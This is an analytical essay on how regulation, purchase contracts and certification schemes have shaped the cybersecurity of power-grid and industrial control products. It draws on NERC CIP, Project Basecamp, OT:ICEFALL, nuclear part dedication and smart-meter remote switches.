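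FERC ordered extensive changes to the standards when it approved them in January 2008, but it set no deadlines. One FERC official estimated that NERC had still not addressed as many as 95% of the changes. FERC also took part in only 10 of the 54 CIP audits and spot checks that the regional bodies carried out in 2009.

FERC's chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, replied that there had been no mandatory cyber security standards before these. FERC could only approve them or send them back, and it approved them so that something would be in force while NERC improved them. He said the section 215 process was ineffective against attacks that threaten national security because it was slow, not confidential and not always responsive to FERC's orders. This was also an argument for giving FERC more power, and the inspector general's first recommendation was that FERC keep asking Congress for it.

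That defence explains the weak first version better than the missing deadlines, which FERC could have set under the law it had. But the audit is limited evidence about the grid itself. Peterson (2011) observed in *FERC Performance Audit re NERC CIP* that the audit assessed FERC's performance, not how well the standards protected anything. The auditors did not check whether utilities complied.

### High, medium and low impact

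Later versions took much of the choice away from utilities. NERC submitted version 4 in February 2011, according to FERC's *Proposed Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards, Version 4* (2011). Version 5, in force since 2016, uses fixed criteria to sort control systems into high, medium and low impact, based on how much harm the grid would suffer if someone disabled or misused them. High-impact systems need the strongest protection and low-impact ones the least. A utility can no longer exempt itself by devising a method that finds nothing critical, but this fix took effect eight years after FERC ordered it.

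The categories rank a system by its place in the grid, which is a poor guide to the risk of many systems failing together. Suppose 40 power plants of 100 megawatts each use the same vendor's controller. Each plant may matter little on its own and so need only light protection, but a single flaw in the controller could shut down all 4,000 megawatts at once. Anderson and Fuloria raised this problem in 2009, when they asked what would happen if a worm disabled many systems that nobody had classed as critical.

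FERC has since faced a similar problem with solar farms, wind farms and batteries. Many were too small for NERC to register, so their owners did not have to follow its standards, but they can all react in the same way during a disturbance. In November 2022 FERC identified a need to register more of them. Registering them makes more owners follow the standards, but still no one has to count how many sites depend on one vendor's product.

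Local distribution remains outside every category because Congress excluded it. NERC cannot close that gap by revising a standard.

### American rules and British guidance

British regulators long left more of these decisions to the company. The Electricity Act of 1989 requires the holder of a transmission licence to run an efficient and economical system, but doesn't specifically require it to be secure. Still, an operator might lose its licence if a cyberattack caused it to lose power. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, part of the security service MI5, brought utilities' security managers together to share experience and press vendors for better products. Anderson and Fuloria call these groups "buyers' clubs". The clubs pressed vendors more directly than CIP-002 did, but Anderson and Fuloria don't measure whether vendors responded.

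Massacci, Ruprai and colleagues, in *Economic Impacts of Rules-based versus Risk-based Cybersecurity Regulations in Critical Infrastructure Providers*, built a model to compare the two approaches. Under pure rules, the regulator decides which protections a company needs, audits them and fines it for any that are missing. Under a pure risk-based system, the company decides, and the regulator fines it only if an attack succeeds. The company's payoff in the model is, in words:

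income allowed by the regulator − spending on rules − spending on its own risk measures − audit penalties − (fines + losses) × chance of a successful attack

Both kinds of spending make an attack less likely to succeed, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An attacker watches the defences and decides how much effort to put in. The regulator's payoff is:

public wealth − income allowed to the company − cost of lacking assurance − damage to society × chance of a successful attack

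The company counts only its own fines and losses, while the regulator counts the damage to everyone. The regulator also gains assurance whenever the company spends more on compliance, even if attacks remain just as likely. A regulator who values assurance highly may therefore prefer strict audits that add little protection.

The company's behaviour can switch abruptly as the penalties change. If penalties of both kinds are low, it does nothing. If audit penalties dominate, it spends only on compliance and stops assessing its own risks. Very strong incentives to comply can make attacks unprofitable, but many companies cannot afford the spending this requires because regulators limit their income.

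Suppose a utility has a fixed security budget of $10 million and spends $4 million on required measures and $6 million on risks that its own engineers found. Complying with a new rule costs another $3 million, which leaves $3 million for the risks the engineers found. If the new measures prevent fewer attacks than the ones the utility dropped to pay for them, the utility becomes less secure even though it still passes its audit.

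Massacci and colleagues don't conclude that guidance is always better. Nearly 400 firms transmit bulk power in the United States, from multinationals to small companies in thinly populated areas. A weak firm can harm its neighbours, and common rules guarantee a minimum standard for all of them. Most European countries have a single national operator, which a regulator can deal with individually. In some countries, however, operators under risk-based rules chose to do very little.

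Many of the security managers who took part favoured detailed rules for less experienced companies and more freedom for experienced ones. The CIP categories instead put the lightest requirements on the least important systems, many of which belong to small companies with few security staff.

The model is more useful for understanding how rules can backfire than for estimating how often they do. Its creators had no data on attackers' rewards or effort, so they tried a range of values. They calibrated the model with National Grid, which operates under both systems and employed one of the creators. The survey they used to classify countries puts France in two categories. The model also doesn't include vendors, so it cannot show whether either approach leads to better products.

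Britain now has the Network and Information Systems Regulations as well as guidance, and *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) lists them among mandatory or semi-mandatory regimes. The EU's NIS2 directive makes senior managers personally liable for failures to comply, but leaves the choice of technical standards open.

### What utilities bought to comply

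A mandatory standard makes it easier for a utility to justify spending on security, because a state commission that might question a voluntary upgrade will probably find it harder to call the cost of a federal requirement imprudent. That argument does little to justify spending beyond the requirement, so vendors have the most to gain from selling what an auditor will check.

According to Anderson and Fuloria, many companies bought large numbers of firewalls and encryption devices to build the "electronic security perimeter" that CIP-005 required. These purchases made it harder for outsiders to reach the control network. But an old Modbus device behind a firewall still accepts commands from anyone who gets inside, and a utility could meet the perimeter requirement without asking the device's vendor to add authentication. The money went to firms that sold protection around control products,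 so the makers of those products had little reason to improve them.

The password rule had a similar effect. A product that accepted six-character passwords already met it, so CIP gave its vendor no reason to support 12. Some old equipment could not handle longer passwords, which made it harder to require them of new products. The inspector general acknowledged this limitation but thought that NERC should have allowed exceptions for the old equipment and set a higher standard for everything else.

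Critics said early on that the standards raised awareness more than they improved protection, and Weiss called compliance a "paperwork exercise" in Automation World's *Making Cyber Security Mandatory*. He later went further, claiming that some utilities demanded anti-malware software on protective relays even though it would impair the relays. Operators normally expect the grid to isolate a fault within a tenth of a second of detecting it, so anything that slows a relay could reduce safety.

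A utility that cares mainly about its audit has reason to keep equipment off the list, and then to buy whatever the rule seems to require for the equipment that remains. It could therefore dodge the standards and also follow them to the point of harming its own equipment, a combination that Alrich (2015), in *Bashing Utilities Joe Weiss Way*, found absurd. But Alrich is right to distrust a general charge against utilities, and Weiss's claim needs test results from actual relays.

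Rules that bind the buyer can also raise the cost of changing vendors. Organisations that balance supply and demand or operate transmission lines need NERC certification, and according to FERC's primer, they may have to obtain it again if they replace their main control system. NERC's standards did not require utilities to manage security risks from their suppliers until CIP-013 took effect in 2020, and CIP-013 does not bind the suppliers themselves.

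## Security requirements in purchase contracts, 2006 to 2014

Customers could refuse to buy insecure controllers even though no standard required manufacturers to make them secure. A utility has most influence over a vendor just before it signs a contract, and from 2006 a group of buyers and government agencies tried to use that influence. But asset owners were "as a rule, not sure what to require", Dale Peterson, head of the security consultancy Digital Bond, said in The Register's *SCADA system makers urged to tighten security*. His firm had asked one supplier to list its product's security settings and was still waiting two months later.

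### A shared text for buyers

In March 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security, Idaho National Laboratory, New York State and the training organisation SANS started writing security terms that any owner of a control system could adapt for its call for bids. Michael Assante, who later became NERC's chief security officer, led the laboratory's side. Rodriguez (2006) wrote in *Common Security Requirement Language for Procurements & Maintenance Contracts* that one aim was to "head off tomorrow's legacy problem".

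The drafters worked from weaknesses that testers had found in real products, such as those Fink and colleagues catalogued. They published the main edition, DHS's *Cyber Security Procurement Language*, in August 2009. By then 242 organisations representing owners, operators and regulators had joined the work, and more than 20 vendors were helping to review and write the text.

DHS offered the text as guidance, so no utility had to use it. The organisers had also planned an "aggregate procurement", in which state and local governments would buy together. In December 2006 they were still working out who would take part, and it is unclear whether the purchase happened.

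### What the clauses oblige a vendor to do

A control system that runs on ordinary PCs arrives with programs it doesn't need, and each one could give an attacker a way in. The 2009 clause on unused software requires the vendor to list and justify every network service the system needs, in normal operation and in an emergency. The vendor must then remove or disable everything else, including games.

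The buyer checks the vendor's list of open ports in two acceptance tests. The vendor first scans all 65,535 ports (the numbered channels through which programs accept network connections) on each device at the factory before delivery, while the system runs as it would in service. If the vendor listed 14 open ports and the scan finds 17, the vendor must justify or close the other three. The vendor repeats the scans after installation, because someone may have switched a service back on while adapting the system to the site.

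The vendor runs these scans itself, so the buyer needs someone who can interpret the results, and a small water utility may not have such a person. Scans are mostly not an option after the system goes live, because they usually disrupt a working control system. For later upgrades, DHS only recommended that vendors repeat the relevant parts of the factory test.

The clauses on flaws are harder to check. The vendor must have a written process for fixing flaws, tell the buyer about any it discovers, explain the cause and supply an update or workaround within an agreed period. If the buyer reports a problem, the vendor has 24 hours to respond with an initial plan. The buyer can see whether a fix arrived on time and can audit the vendor's master list of flaws. But it can't detect a flaw the vendor keeps off the list, and it can't use an acceptance test to find out how the vendor will handle flaws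 discovered later.

In April 2014 the Energy Sector Control Systems Working Group, made up of utilities and government agencies, published a version for electricity, oil and gas with Energy Department funding, *Cybersecurity Procurement Language for Energy Delivery Systems* (2014). Some of its terms are tougher than those from 2009, which only required a vendor to disclose known backdoors, or ways around the login. Under the 2014 terms, the vendor also had to confirm in writing that it had deleted any backdoors it had created, and the buyer gained a right to inspect the vendor's premises. The group suggested 7, 14 or 21 days as deadlines for fixing critical flaws.

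Other terms became looser. The 24-hour deadline turned into a blank for buyer and vendor to fill in, and the clauses no longer came with matching factory and site tests. The group advised against copying the text directly into a contract, and the two sides could drop any term they agreed added no value. That flexibility makes sense for a text that has to cover everything from a single relay to a whole substation, but it is less helpful to a locked-in utility, which has little leverage in negotiating the blanks.

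In Control Global's *DOE Cyber Security Procurement Language* (2014), Weiss, the control-system consultant, thought the new text covered networks well but did little for sensors and the devices that physically move equipment.

### Why a vendor listens to a group

A single utility can put all these clauses in its call for bids and still find no vendor willing to meet them. Suppose that adding authentication to a controller would cost a vendor $5 million and that one utility's order brings $1 million in profit. If the utility insists on authentication, the vendor forgoes $1 million by refusing but loses $4 million by agreeing. Its rivals make the same calculation, so none of them offers the utility a controller with authentication.

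If eight utilities insist on the same feature, the first vendor to build it can earn $8 million after spending $5 million. Competition then favours the more secure product. But if three vendors build the feature and split the orders evenly, each earns less than $2.7 million. For all three to break even, the buying group would need 15 members, or members willing to pay more.

Anderson and Fuloria argue that the British buyers' clubs of utility security managers could put more pressure on vendors than a utility acting alone, and direct it better. Members could compare what a vendor had told each of them, which made it harder for the vendor to claim that nobody else had asked for a feature.

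The American contract language could put some of the same pressure on vendors without any meetings between buyers, if the same clause kept appearing in separate tenders. A very large buyer may not need a group, as when Shell asked its suppliers for Achilles test certificates. The calculation also applies to utilities that buy AI jointly.

However, joint pressure works only if vendors believe the group might buy elsewhere. A utility ten years into a 25-year commitment can't credibly make that threat, so joint pressure should work best on new purchases. Each utility also has a reason to let others demand improvements, since it can buy the improved controller later without having delayed its own project. The case for the British approach is mostly theoretical without measured results from the clubs.

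### The Aurora generator test

In the Aurora test on March 4, 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory disconnected a generator from the grid and reconnected it out of step several times, until the mechanical stress damaged it. Utilities had known for years that reconnecting a generator out of step was dangerous, as *NERC Aurora Alert Update* (Francis, 2011) reminded a transmission company's customers. The test showed that someone could cause the damage on purpose through a control system. EPRI, the electric industry's research institute, pointed out that an ordinary switching mistake could have the same effect.

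The government released a video of the test that September. In October a House subcommittee held a hearing, which the House Committee on Homeland Security published in 2009 as *The Cyber Threat to Control Systems*.

Contract terms for software, such as requirements to remove unused programs and fix flaws, made it harder for an attacker to reach a generator's controls, but the physical hazard remained if an attacker reached them. Utilities could also add protective equipment to stop a badly timed reconnection, but this meant spending money on generators they already owned.

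NERC's first advisory on Aurora only recommended action and tied its recommendations to CIP-002, the standard under which most generation owners had declared nothing critical. Weiss wrote in Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed* that very few utilities had done anything, but gave no count. NERC issued another alert in October 2010, more than three years after the Aurora test. NERC described the measures in it as recommendations, although SC Magazine's *NERC requiring power companies to mitigate Aurora flaw* presented the alert as an order.

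Some of the delay may have been technical, because protective equipment that reacts wrongly can disconnect a healthy generator. Weiss reported in Control Global's *Why has Aurora become so political* that the Defense Department supported two utilities that were installing Aurora protection to show that it would not harm reliability. It is unclear how many other utilities had installed it by 2014.

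### Project Basecamp

Digital Bond organised Project Basecamp, a more direct check on what vendors were selling. Six volunteer researchers examined seven controllers and similar field devices, the small computers that read sensors and operate valves or circuit breakers. One device stopped working early on, and the other six came from GE, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric, Koyo and Schweitzer. All of these vendors except Koyo had equipment in extensive use on the electric grid, according to *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors*, an alert from ICS-CERT, the DHS team that handles control-system incidents.

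The researchers presented their results in January 2012. According to Digital Bond's *PLC Security*, they had found backdoors, poorly protected passwords and ways to change a device's program. Many of these were normal functions that the device performed for anyone who could reach it, and Digital Bond called such products "insecure by design". More than two years earlier, DHS had published a clause calling for authentication and access control in this kind of equipment.

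GE's D20ME was the extreme case. Digital Bond's *Project Basecamp* (2012) reported that it was still widely used in critical infrastructure, although its processor dated from 1987 and its operating system had reached end of life in 1999. A routine network scan crashed it. A buyer that ran the factory scan in the 2009 text would probably have discovered this before delivery, but many D20s must have been in service long before 2009.

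The researchers did not tell the vendors or ICS-CERT about the weaknesses before going public, and they released software that demonstrated some of them. Threatpost's *More from Basecamp* reported that an ICS-CERT official, Kevin Hemsley, challenged the decision at the presentation. ICS-CERT warned that the release made attacks more likely. Peterson argued that ten years of quieter warnings had achieved almost nothing, and that owners who saw how weak their controllers were might finally demand replacements.

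The vendors reacted very differently. Digital Bond's *Lost Decade in SCADA* (2012) reports that after a week, Schweitzer and Rockwell had both asked for details. Schweitzer had also begun to document a login level in its older products, and Rockwell had issued general bulletins. Digital Bond had heard nothing from GE or Schneider. Two and a half years later, Digital Bond (2014) reported that Schneider had neither fixed the central weakness in its controller nor announced a plan to. Digital Bond both ran the tests and was the main judge of the responses, so it may have missed work that vendors did privately.

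Rockwell's response is the best documented. It released patches in July 2012, and its own engineers found further flaws while investigating the reported ones. But ICS-CERT's *Rockwell Automation ControlLogix PLC Vulnerabilities* (2013) shows that what Rockwell could fix depended heavily on the age of the equipment. Its newer communication module could already check that an update to its internal software was genuine, but Rockwell was still studying whether it could add that check to the older module. One small controller's hardware was too limited for any update to fix a weakness in the password system.

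Some of the weaknesses came from a communication protocol that Rockwell shared with other manufacturers. Reid Wightman, who led the project, thought these weaknesses could affect products from about 300 vendors, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2013). Rockwell could not have repaired the protocol alone, even if a customer had insisted.

### New purchases and installed equipment

There are signs that people knew about the contract language, but no figures on how many utilities used it. In July 2009, the U.S. Department of Energy adapted part of it for smart-meter networks in *Wireless Procurement Language in Support of Advanced Metering Infrastructure Security*. In Control Global's *Purchasing Language for SCADA systems*, a trade editor recalled hearing about the original contract language from a Siemens employee, so at least one vendor knew about it. Utilities rarely publish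 their contracts, so it is hard to compare products bought with and without the clauses.

Basecamp's results can't show whether the clauses were beginning to influence designs either. Most of the tested devices had designs from before 2009, and a vendor needs years to bring out a new controller. The results do show that a buyer in 2012 had little to choose from.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Cyberexperts* reported that by January 2014 Peterson saw limited progress on servers and workstations and almost none on controllers. One would expect roughly this pattern if contracts had worked where compliance was easy. A vendor can remove games from a server in an afternoon, while adding authentication may require a new controller and a new protocol. But makers of ordinary office software were also improving their security over the same years, and control-system vendors that used that software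 benefited regardless of what their contracts required.

*Project Basecamp* (Control System Security, 2012) reports that at a debate on Basecamp's findings, more of the resistance to authentication came from users than from vendors. If that was typical, many utilities were not pressing for a feature they were supposed to demand under the contract language.

Digital Bond's *GE D20 Fail* (2012) advised owners to stop new projects unless the vendor offered a secure controller or a path to one with dates and prices. It suggested replacing installed controllers within three years if they had three to seven years of life left. Controllers often run around the clock without a spare, and the device itself is often not the main cost of replacing it. A utility that followed this advice would also have had to justify to its state commission why it was retiring working equipment early.

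About four years after Basecamp, Digital Bond reported that several of the vendors it had tested were adding authenticated protocols and checks on software updates. Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023), in *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, examined 45 actively used product families from ten major vendors and found at least one trivial vulnerability in every family. Both reports can be right, because a vendor can sell a better controller while its customers keep running the old one for another 15 years.

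## Certification of control products and its record

A utility without the staff to interpret a port scan can ask the vendor for a certificate instead. An outside laboratory then checks the product, and the vendor usually pays.

Buyers can use a certificate to tell good vendors from bad ones only if the extra profit it brings is more than it costs a good vendor and less than it costs a bad one. Suppose a certificate brings a vendor $300,000 in extra profit and the laboratory charges $100,000. A vendor whose controller already checks who is sending commands pays the fee and gains $200,000. A vendor whose controller accepts commands from anyone would first have to redesign it for $2 million, so it doesn't apply. But if the laboratory never tests whether the controller checks the sender, both vendors pay $100,000 and get the certificate.

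### How certification schemes fail

The best-known certification scheme for computer security, the Common Criteria, replaced slower ones. Under an earlier American standard, the Orange Book, government engineers examined products. This often took two to three years, so certified products lagged well behind the market. Under the Common Criteria, governments still issue the certificates, but vendors choose and pay commercial laboratories to do most of the examining. In their paper on certification, Anderson and Fuloria drew on this scheme and others to classify what goes wrong.

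Certification tests sometimes suit the vendor. American standards for high-security locks specified how long a lock must resist picking but did not mention "bumping", in which an intruder inserts a cut-down key and taps it with a soft hammer until the pins jump clear. Most high-security locks on the market turned out to be easy to open with this and similar techniques. Anderson and Fuloria attribute this to vendors having in effect written the standards.

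A laboratory may also examine too little of the product. The IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant device that banks used to protect encryption keys, earned the highest grade under another American standard, but the evaluation left out IBM's banking software, and most of IBM's customers had not realised this. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, explain how an attacker could extract the keys without breaking into the hardware. For compatibility with older systems, the device could generate short keys, which an attacker in 2001 could find in two days by trying every possibility. The attacker could then join two short keys into a long one, have the device encrypt its other keys with it for export, and decrypt them.

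When evaluation laboratories compete for customers, vendors have a reason to choose the most lenient. Governments license Common Criteria laboratories to prevent this, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of none that had lost its licence, and strict laboratories complained of losing business. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, were insecure. The French wrote a specification that suited French industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain did not challenge the result because doing so would have undermined confidence in its own licensing system.

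Certificates can also attract the firms that least deserve them, which economists call adverse selection. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, put the condition for a useful certificate in a form that researchers can check against data:

P(certified | trustworthy) > P(certified | untrustworthy)

Edelman compared popular websites with and without the TRUSTe privacy seal, about half a million in all, using data from automated visits that looked for spam, spyware and scams. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. A visitor should therefore have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves.

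TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion and replied that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification. That figure does not show that the other 88% were better than sites that never applied. However, Edelman sat on the advisory board of the firm that supplied the data, and he counted against sites some practices that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as heavy emailing. A rival seal program, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, although the difference from other sites could be due to chance. The program was slow, built up a backlog and eventually closed to new applicants.

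Finally, a certificate can lose its meaning when the vendor updates the product. Microsoft's Windows Server 2003 received a Common Criteria certificate in February 2008, and more vulnerabilities were discovered afterwards. Customers could either install the patches and run software that the laboratory had not examined, or keep running software with known flaws.

Anderson and Fuloria still thought certification could work for control systems. In many of the failed schemes, the people who relied on the certificate had no say in it. Utilities and oil companies choose their own equipment and lose money when it fails, so a scheme for them only has to address the vendor knowing more than the buyer. Anderson and Fuloria wanted buyers to drive private schemes, and certifiers to examine how vendors handle flaw reports and test patches. They thought governments should probably not regulate the certifiers,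 except possibly for smart meters. Britain and Germany set up official certification for those meters.

Their own example of six refineries weakens this argument, because each owner would demand certification only as strict as its own share of the loss justifies.

### Achilles and Shell's purchasing policy

In 2009, Shell planned to make Achilles Level 1, a certificate from the Canadian security firm Wurldtech, part of its purchasing requirements and factory tests for controllers, according to Control Global's *Wurldtech and Shell announce global cooperation for increased infrastructure protection*.

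The Achilles test measures how well a device copes with difficult network traffic. Schneider Electric's *Cyber-Security Update* (2014) lists the protocols it covers, all basic ones that office computers also use. The test was useful, since the GE controller that crashed during a routine network scan in Project Basecamp would presumably have failed it. But a controller can pass and still open a circuit breaker for anyone who sends it a correctly formed Modbus command, because the Level 1 test does not cover Modbus.

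Shell soon went further, requiring vendors of its process control systems to conform from January 2011 to a standard from WIB, an international association of instrument users, according to Control Global's *New cybersecurity standard for process control industries issued* (2010). More than 50 organisations had commented on the standard, which set bronze, silver and gold levels for matters such as default passwords and patching. At least one power company, the Belgian utility Electrabel, also used it, asking control-system vendors to fill in a table showing how they complied.

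Buyers had written good requirements, but the checks on whether vendors met them were weak. Dale Peterson's *WIB Vendor Security Certification Process* (2010) found that almost all the required evidence was a signed statement from one of the vendor's senior managers. WIB had chosen Wurldtech, which helped write the requirements, as the first certifier without publishing any criteria for certifiers. Digital Bond pointed out that the sample contract clause named Wurldtech's own certificate, to be supplied "at no cost" to the buyer. Peterson, whose firm had worked for Wurldtech, still planned to recommend the requirements to clients, but he doubted that the certificate added much to them.

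Security professionals have little faith in this sort of evidence. *The Economics of Assurance Activities* (Such, Gouglidis and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 115 security professionals and others in the field. Respondents rated reviews of self-assessment forms among the least effective methods and among the cheapest. They considered simulated attacks the most effective, but expensive. The survey asked about the security of organisations rather than products, but a vendor choosing between certificates faces the same cost difference.

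Shell's purchasing power got vendors to take part, which many utilities could not have done alone, but it did not ensure that anyone examined the products closely. Achilles's independence became harder to judge once GE, which makes control systems itself, was running the scheme. GE (2018) did announce that an independent Japanese company could test devices and issue Achilles certificates.

### What IEC 62443 certificates cover

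IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. ISASecure, whose members include vendors, buyers and government agencies, runs certification schemes based on the series, and independent accredited bodies do the assessments. ISASecure's *Building Secure Foundations and Strengthening Your Business Relationships through ISA/IEC 62443 Certifications* describes the main schemes.

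| Certificate | What it covers | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Security Development Lifecycle Assurance (SDLA) | A vendor's development process | How the vendor designs, tests and patches its products |
| Component Security Assurance (CSA) | One component, such as a controller or a program | The development process and the component's security functions, with a search for vulnerabilities |
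| System Security Assurance (SSA) | An integrated control system from one supplier | The development process and the security of the whole system |
| Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA), from 2026 | A working site | The owner's policies, staff, contractors and installed equipment |

A buyer can easily confuse certification of a vendor's development process with certification of a product. Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, a major maker of protective relays, holds a company-wide certificate for its development process. The certificate is evidence that the company works carefully, but no assessor had to test a particular relay to grant it.

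A component certificate covers a particular product, and often only particular versions of it. ISASecure's *ISA/IEC 62443-4-2 Certified Components* lists three releases of Honeywell's Experion C300 controller separately, dated August, October and November 2018, so Honeywell evidently kept its certification up to date that autumn. For ABB's AC 800M controller, the register lists version 6.0 in March 2020 and version 7.0 in November 2025. A process certificate remains valid through an update but doesn't show that the new version is safe, so a buyer of frequently updated software would want both process and component certificates.

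The certificates also come in four levels, from Level 1, meant to protect against unintentional misuse, to Level 4, meant to protect against attackers working for a state. ISASecure's *Component Security Assurance (CSA) Certification* explains that higher levels require more security functions, while the search for vulnerabilities stays almost the same. About two thirds of the register's nearly 100 entries are at Level 1, five are at Level 3 and none is at Level 4. Wetzels and colleagues point out that each level includes the requirements of the one below. An assessor may therefore accept an authentication feature at Level 1 and never examine it more closely when the vendor applies for a higher level.

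### OT:ICEFALL

In June 2022 the security company Forescout published *OT:ICEFALL*, the largest public test of how secure certified products are. It disclosed 56 vulnerabilities in products from ten vendors, and 74% of the affected product families had some form of security certification. CISA (2022), the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued advisories on many of the vulnerabilities. Wetzels and colleagues published the academic version of this work.

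The researchers recorded the traffic between each device and its software, then reverse-engineered the programs to find out what each message did. They checked whether the device verified the sender and protected dangerous operations, such as stopping a controller or replacing its internal software. A colleague reviewed every finding. Only 51% of the devices had any authentication for software updates, and 78% did not use cryptographic signatures to check that updates were genuine.

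In some of the products, the engineer's PC required a password to send commands, but the controller accepted the same commands from another computer without one. An assessor who checks only that a feature exists will see the password prompt and approve it. To find the flaw, the assessor has to study the vendor's proprietary protocol. Forescout needed between one day and two person-weeks to decipher a single protocol, and five to six person-months for a complex system with several. A laboratory that competes on price has little reason to spend that long unless the certification scheme requires it.

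The 74% figure is easy to misread because many of the certificates never covered the flaws. DuoCircle's *A Summary of Forescout's OT:ICEFALL Outlining 56 Vulnerabilities in Vendors Worldwide* puts the Achilles communications certificate at 44% and ISASecure's component certificate at 12%. Its figures add up to 65%, so the breakdown is incomplete. An Achilles certificate may be accurate even on a controller with no authentication, so a buyer would be wrong to take it as evidence of good security in general.

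The study also can't show whether certified products are better than others. Every product family in the sample had a flaw, so the researchers had no flawless group for comparison, whereas Edelman could compare trustworthy and untrustworthy websites. Certified products may have had fewer or less serious flaws, but the researchers did not report that comparison. Forescout sells network monitoring, which it recommends as protection against these flaws. Vendors disputed some findings. The researchers gave way on fewer than five and published between 10 and 15 without agreement. Even so, the study is strong evidence against treating a certificate as proof that someone has looked for obvious weaknesses.

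Wetzels and colleagues also found a source of correlated failure that product certificates can easily miss. Controllers from at least a dozen manufacturers, including ABB, Emerson and Yokogawa, used the same program, ProConOS, or its protocols to run their control logic. Earlier public warnings about ProConOS had named only its maker, Phoenix Contact, so utilities that had bought a different brand to spread their risk may have had the same flaw without knowing it.

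Forescout found more flaws over the following year, and its *OT:ICEFALL* project page now lists 61 in products from 13 manufacturers. The page also reports that incomplete patches from some vendors led to new vulnerabilities. Vendors have also had newer products certified. Saia-Burgess, whose older controllers were in the study, obtained a Level 3 certificate for a new one in January 2024, and Emerson obtained Level 1 for an Ovation controller in September 2023. ISASecure's newer scheme for internet-connected industrial devices includes periodic audits of how vendors maintain certified products, much as Anderson and Fuloria had recommended.

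Certification doesn't help much with equipment already in service. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) describes manufacturers starting to build security into their devices while many owners leave known flaws unpatched for years.

### Nuclear power and the suppliers who left

US nuclear plants buy safety-related parts under much stricter rules. These are the parts a plant relies on to shut down the reactor, keep it shut down and prevent a dangerous release of radiation. Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations sets 18 quality-assurance criteria for these parts, covering design, purchasing, testing, records and audits. The plant's owner must pass the relevant requirements on to its suppliers and check that they comply. Utilities share many of these audits through a joint organisation, NUPIC, so a supplier doesn't have to host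 a separate team from every customer.

Nuclear law also imposes duties directly on vendors, which the Federal Power Act does not do for grid equipment. Under Part 21 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations, a company that supplies a safety-related part must evaluate possible defects and report those that could create a substantial safety hazard. The NRC can inspect the company and penalise executives who knowingly fail to report.

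A vendor can avoid most of these duties by not selling parts as nuclear-grade. Suppose a relay maker spends $600,000 a year on its nuclear quality programme and earns $400,000 from nuclear customers. It will probably close the programme and keep selling the same relay to factories. Many suppliers left the nuclear market after US reactor orders dried up in the late 1970s. The number of US nuclear certificates from ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, appears to have fallen by at least two thirds between the 1980s and the late 2000s, though industry counts differ. In 1991 the NRC noted that plants were buying more ordinary commercial parts because fewer qualified suppliers remained. Lack of orders probably did more than strict rules to drive suppliers away, although the rules made a small market less worth serving.

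Plants filled the gap with commercial-grade dedication, in which the buyer or a specialist firm establishes that an ordinary part is good enough for a safety function. Engineers first work out what the part has to do in an accident and how it could fail. They then choose the characteristics that matter, such as a relay's operating voltage, its response time and whether it still works during an earthquake. To verify them, they can:

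- test and inspect the part themselves
- examine the manufacturer's quality controls
- watch the part being made
- use the part's performance record, usually together with another method

Whoever dedicates the part then becomes responsible for reporting its defects under Part 21. The original manufacturer may not know that its relay is in a nuclear plant.

For 40 relays at $2,000 each, $100,000 of analysis and testing raises the cost to $4,500 per relay. This may well be cheaper than paying a manufacturer to maintain a quality programme. But in the late 1980s, NRC inspectors found widespread weaknesses in plants' dedication programmes.

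Software is harder to dedicate because engineers can't measure its quality as they measure a relay's voltage. Under guidance from the 1990s, they examine how the vendor wrote and tested the program and how it controls changes and reports errors, which requires the vendor's cooperation. In 2022 the NRC accepted a way for plants to use certificates under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, as evidence that a digital device is dependable. A certificate replaces some of the plant's own review of the vendor's process, but the plant still has to show that the device suits its particular job.

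If a utility demands more than vendors will supply, it can lower its requirements, pay a vendor enough to meet them, do without the product or check the product itself. Nuclear plants could do their own checking because they had engineers, a legal duty that justified the cost and parts that seldom changed. AI models change far more often, unless the vendor agrees to keep one version available.

A small water company has neither the engineers to check a control product itself nor a legal duty to do so. It could share the work with other utilities, as nuclear plants do through NUPIC, but only if they all ran the same version of the product in similar conditions. The utilities would also have to persuade their state commissions to let them charge customers for checks that no regulation requires.

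## Smart meters in the United States, Britain and Germany

In 2009 the United States began paying utilities to install smart meters quickly. British energy suppliers installed millions of meters before the country had a common system for communicating with them. Germany required vendors to pass a security certification before mass installation could start. The devices were similar, so comparing the three countries gives some idea of what a government gains and loses by putting speed or certification first.

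A smart meter records a household's energy use about every half hour and automatically sends the readings to the energy company. A supplier can also use the meter to change the tariff remotely or move the household from monthly bills to prepayment, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science office. In many countries, the electricity meter also contains a switch that can cut off the supply.

### The remote off switch

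Utilities wanted the remote switch mainly to deal with unpaid bills. Moving a European customer to a prepayment meter could require a court order and a home visit, sometimes with a risk of violence to staff. With the switch, the supplier changes the payment mode from its office, and the meter cuts off the power when the credit runs out. *Smart meter security* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2011) reports that prepayment meters in South Africa reduced the cost of collecting payments from about 10% of turnover to about 5%.

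A utility can put that saving in a business case, so a vendor has good reason to include the switch. The danger is much harder to price. *Who controls the off switch?*, a 2010 paper by Anderson and Fuloria, describes a hypothetical attacker who takes over the central computer, tells every meter to cut off the supply, and then changes the meters' cryptographic keys so the company can't turn them back on. Homes would have no power until someone physically bypassed or replaced each meter.

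Ordinary meters fail one at a time, but the switch could make many smart meters fail together. Suppose a company has 4 million meters and 1 in 1,000 fails each year, so its staff replace about 11 a day. If one command disabled all 4 million overnight, 2,000 electricians each replacing ten a day would need 200 days to replace them.

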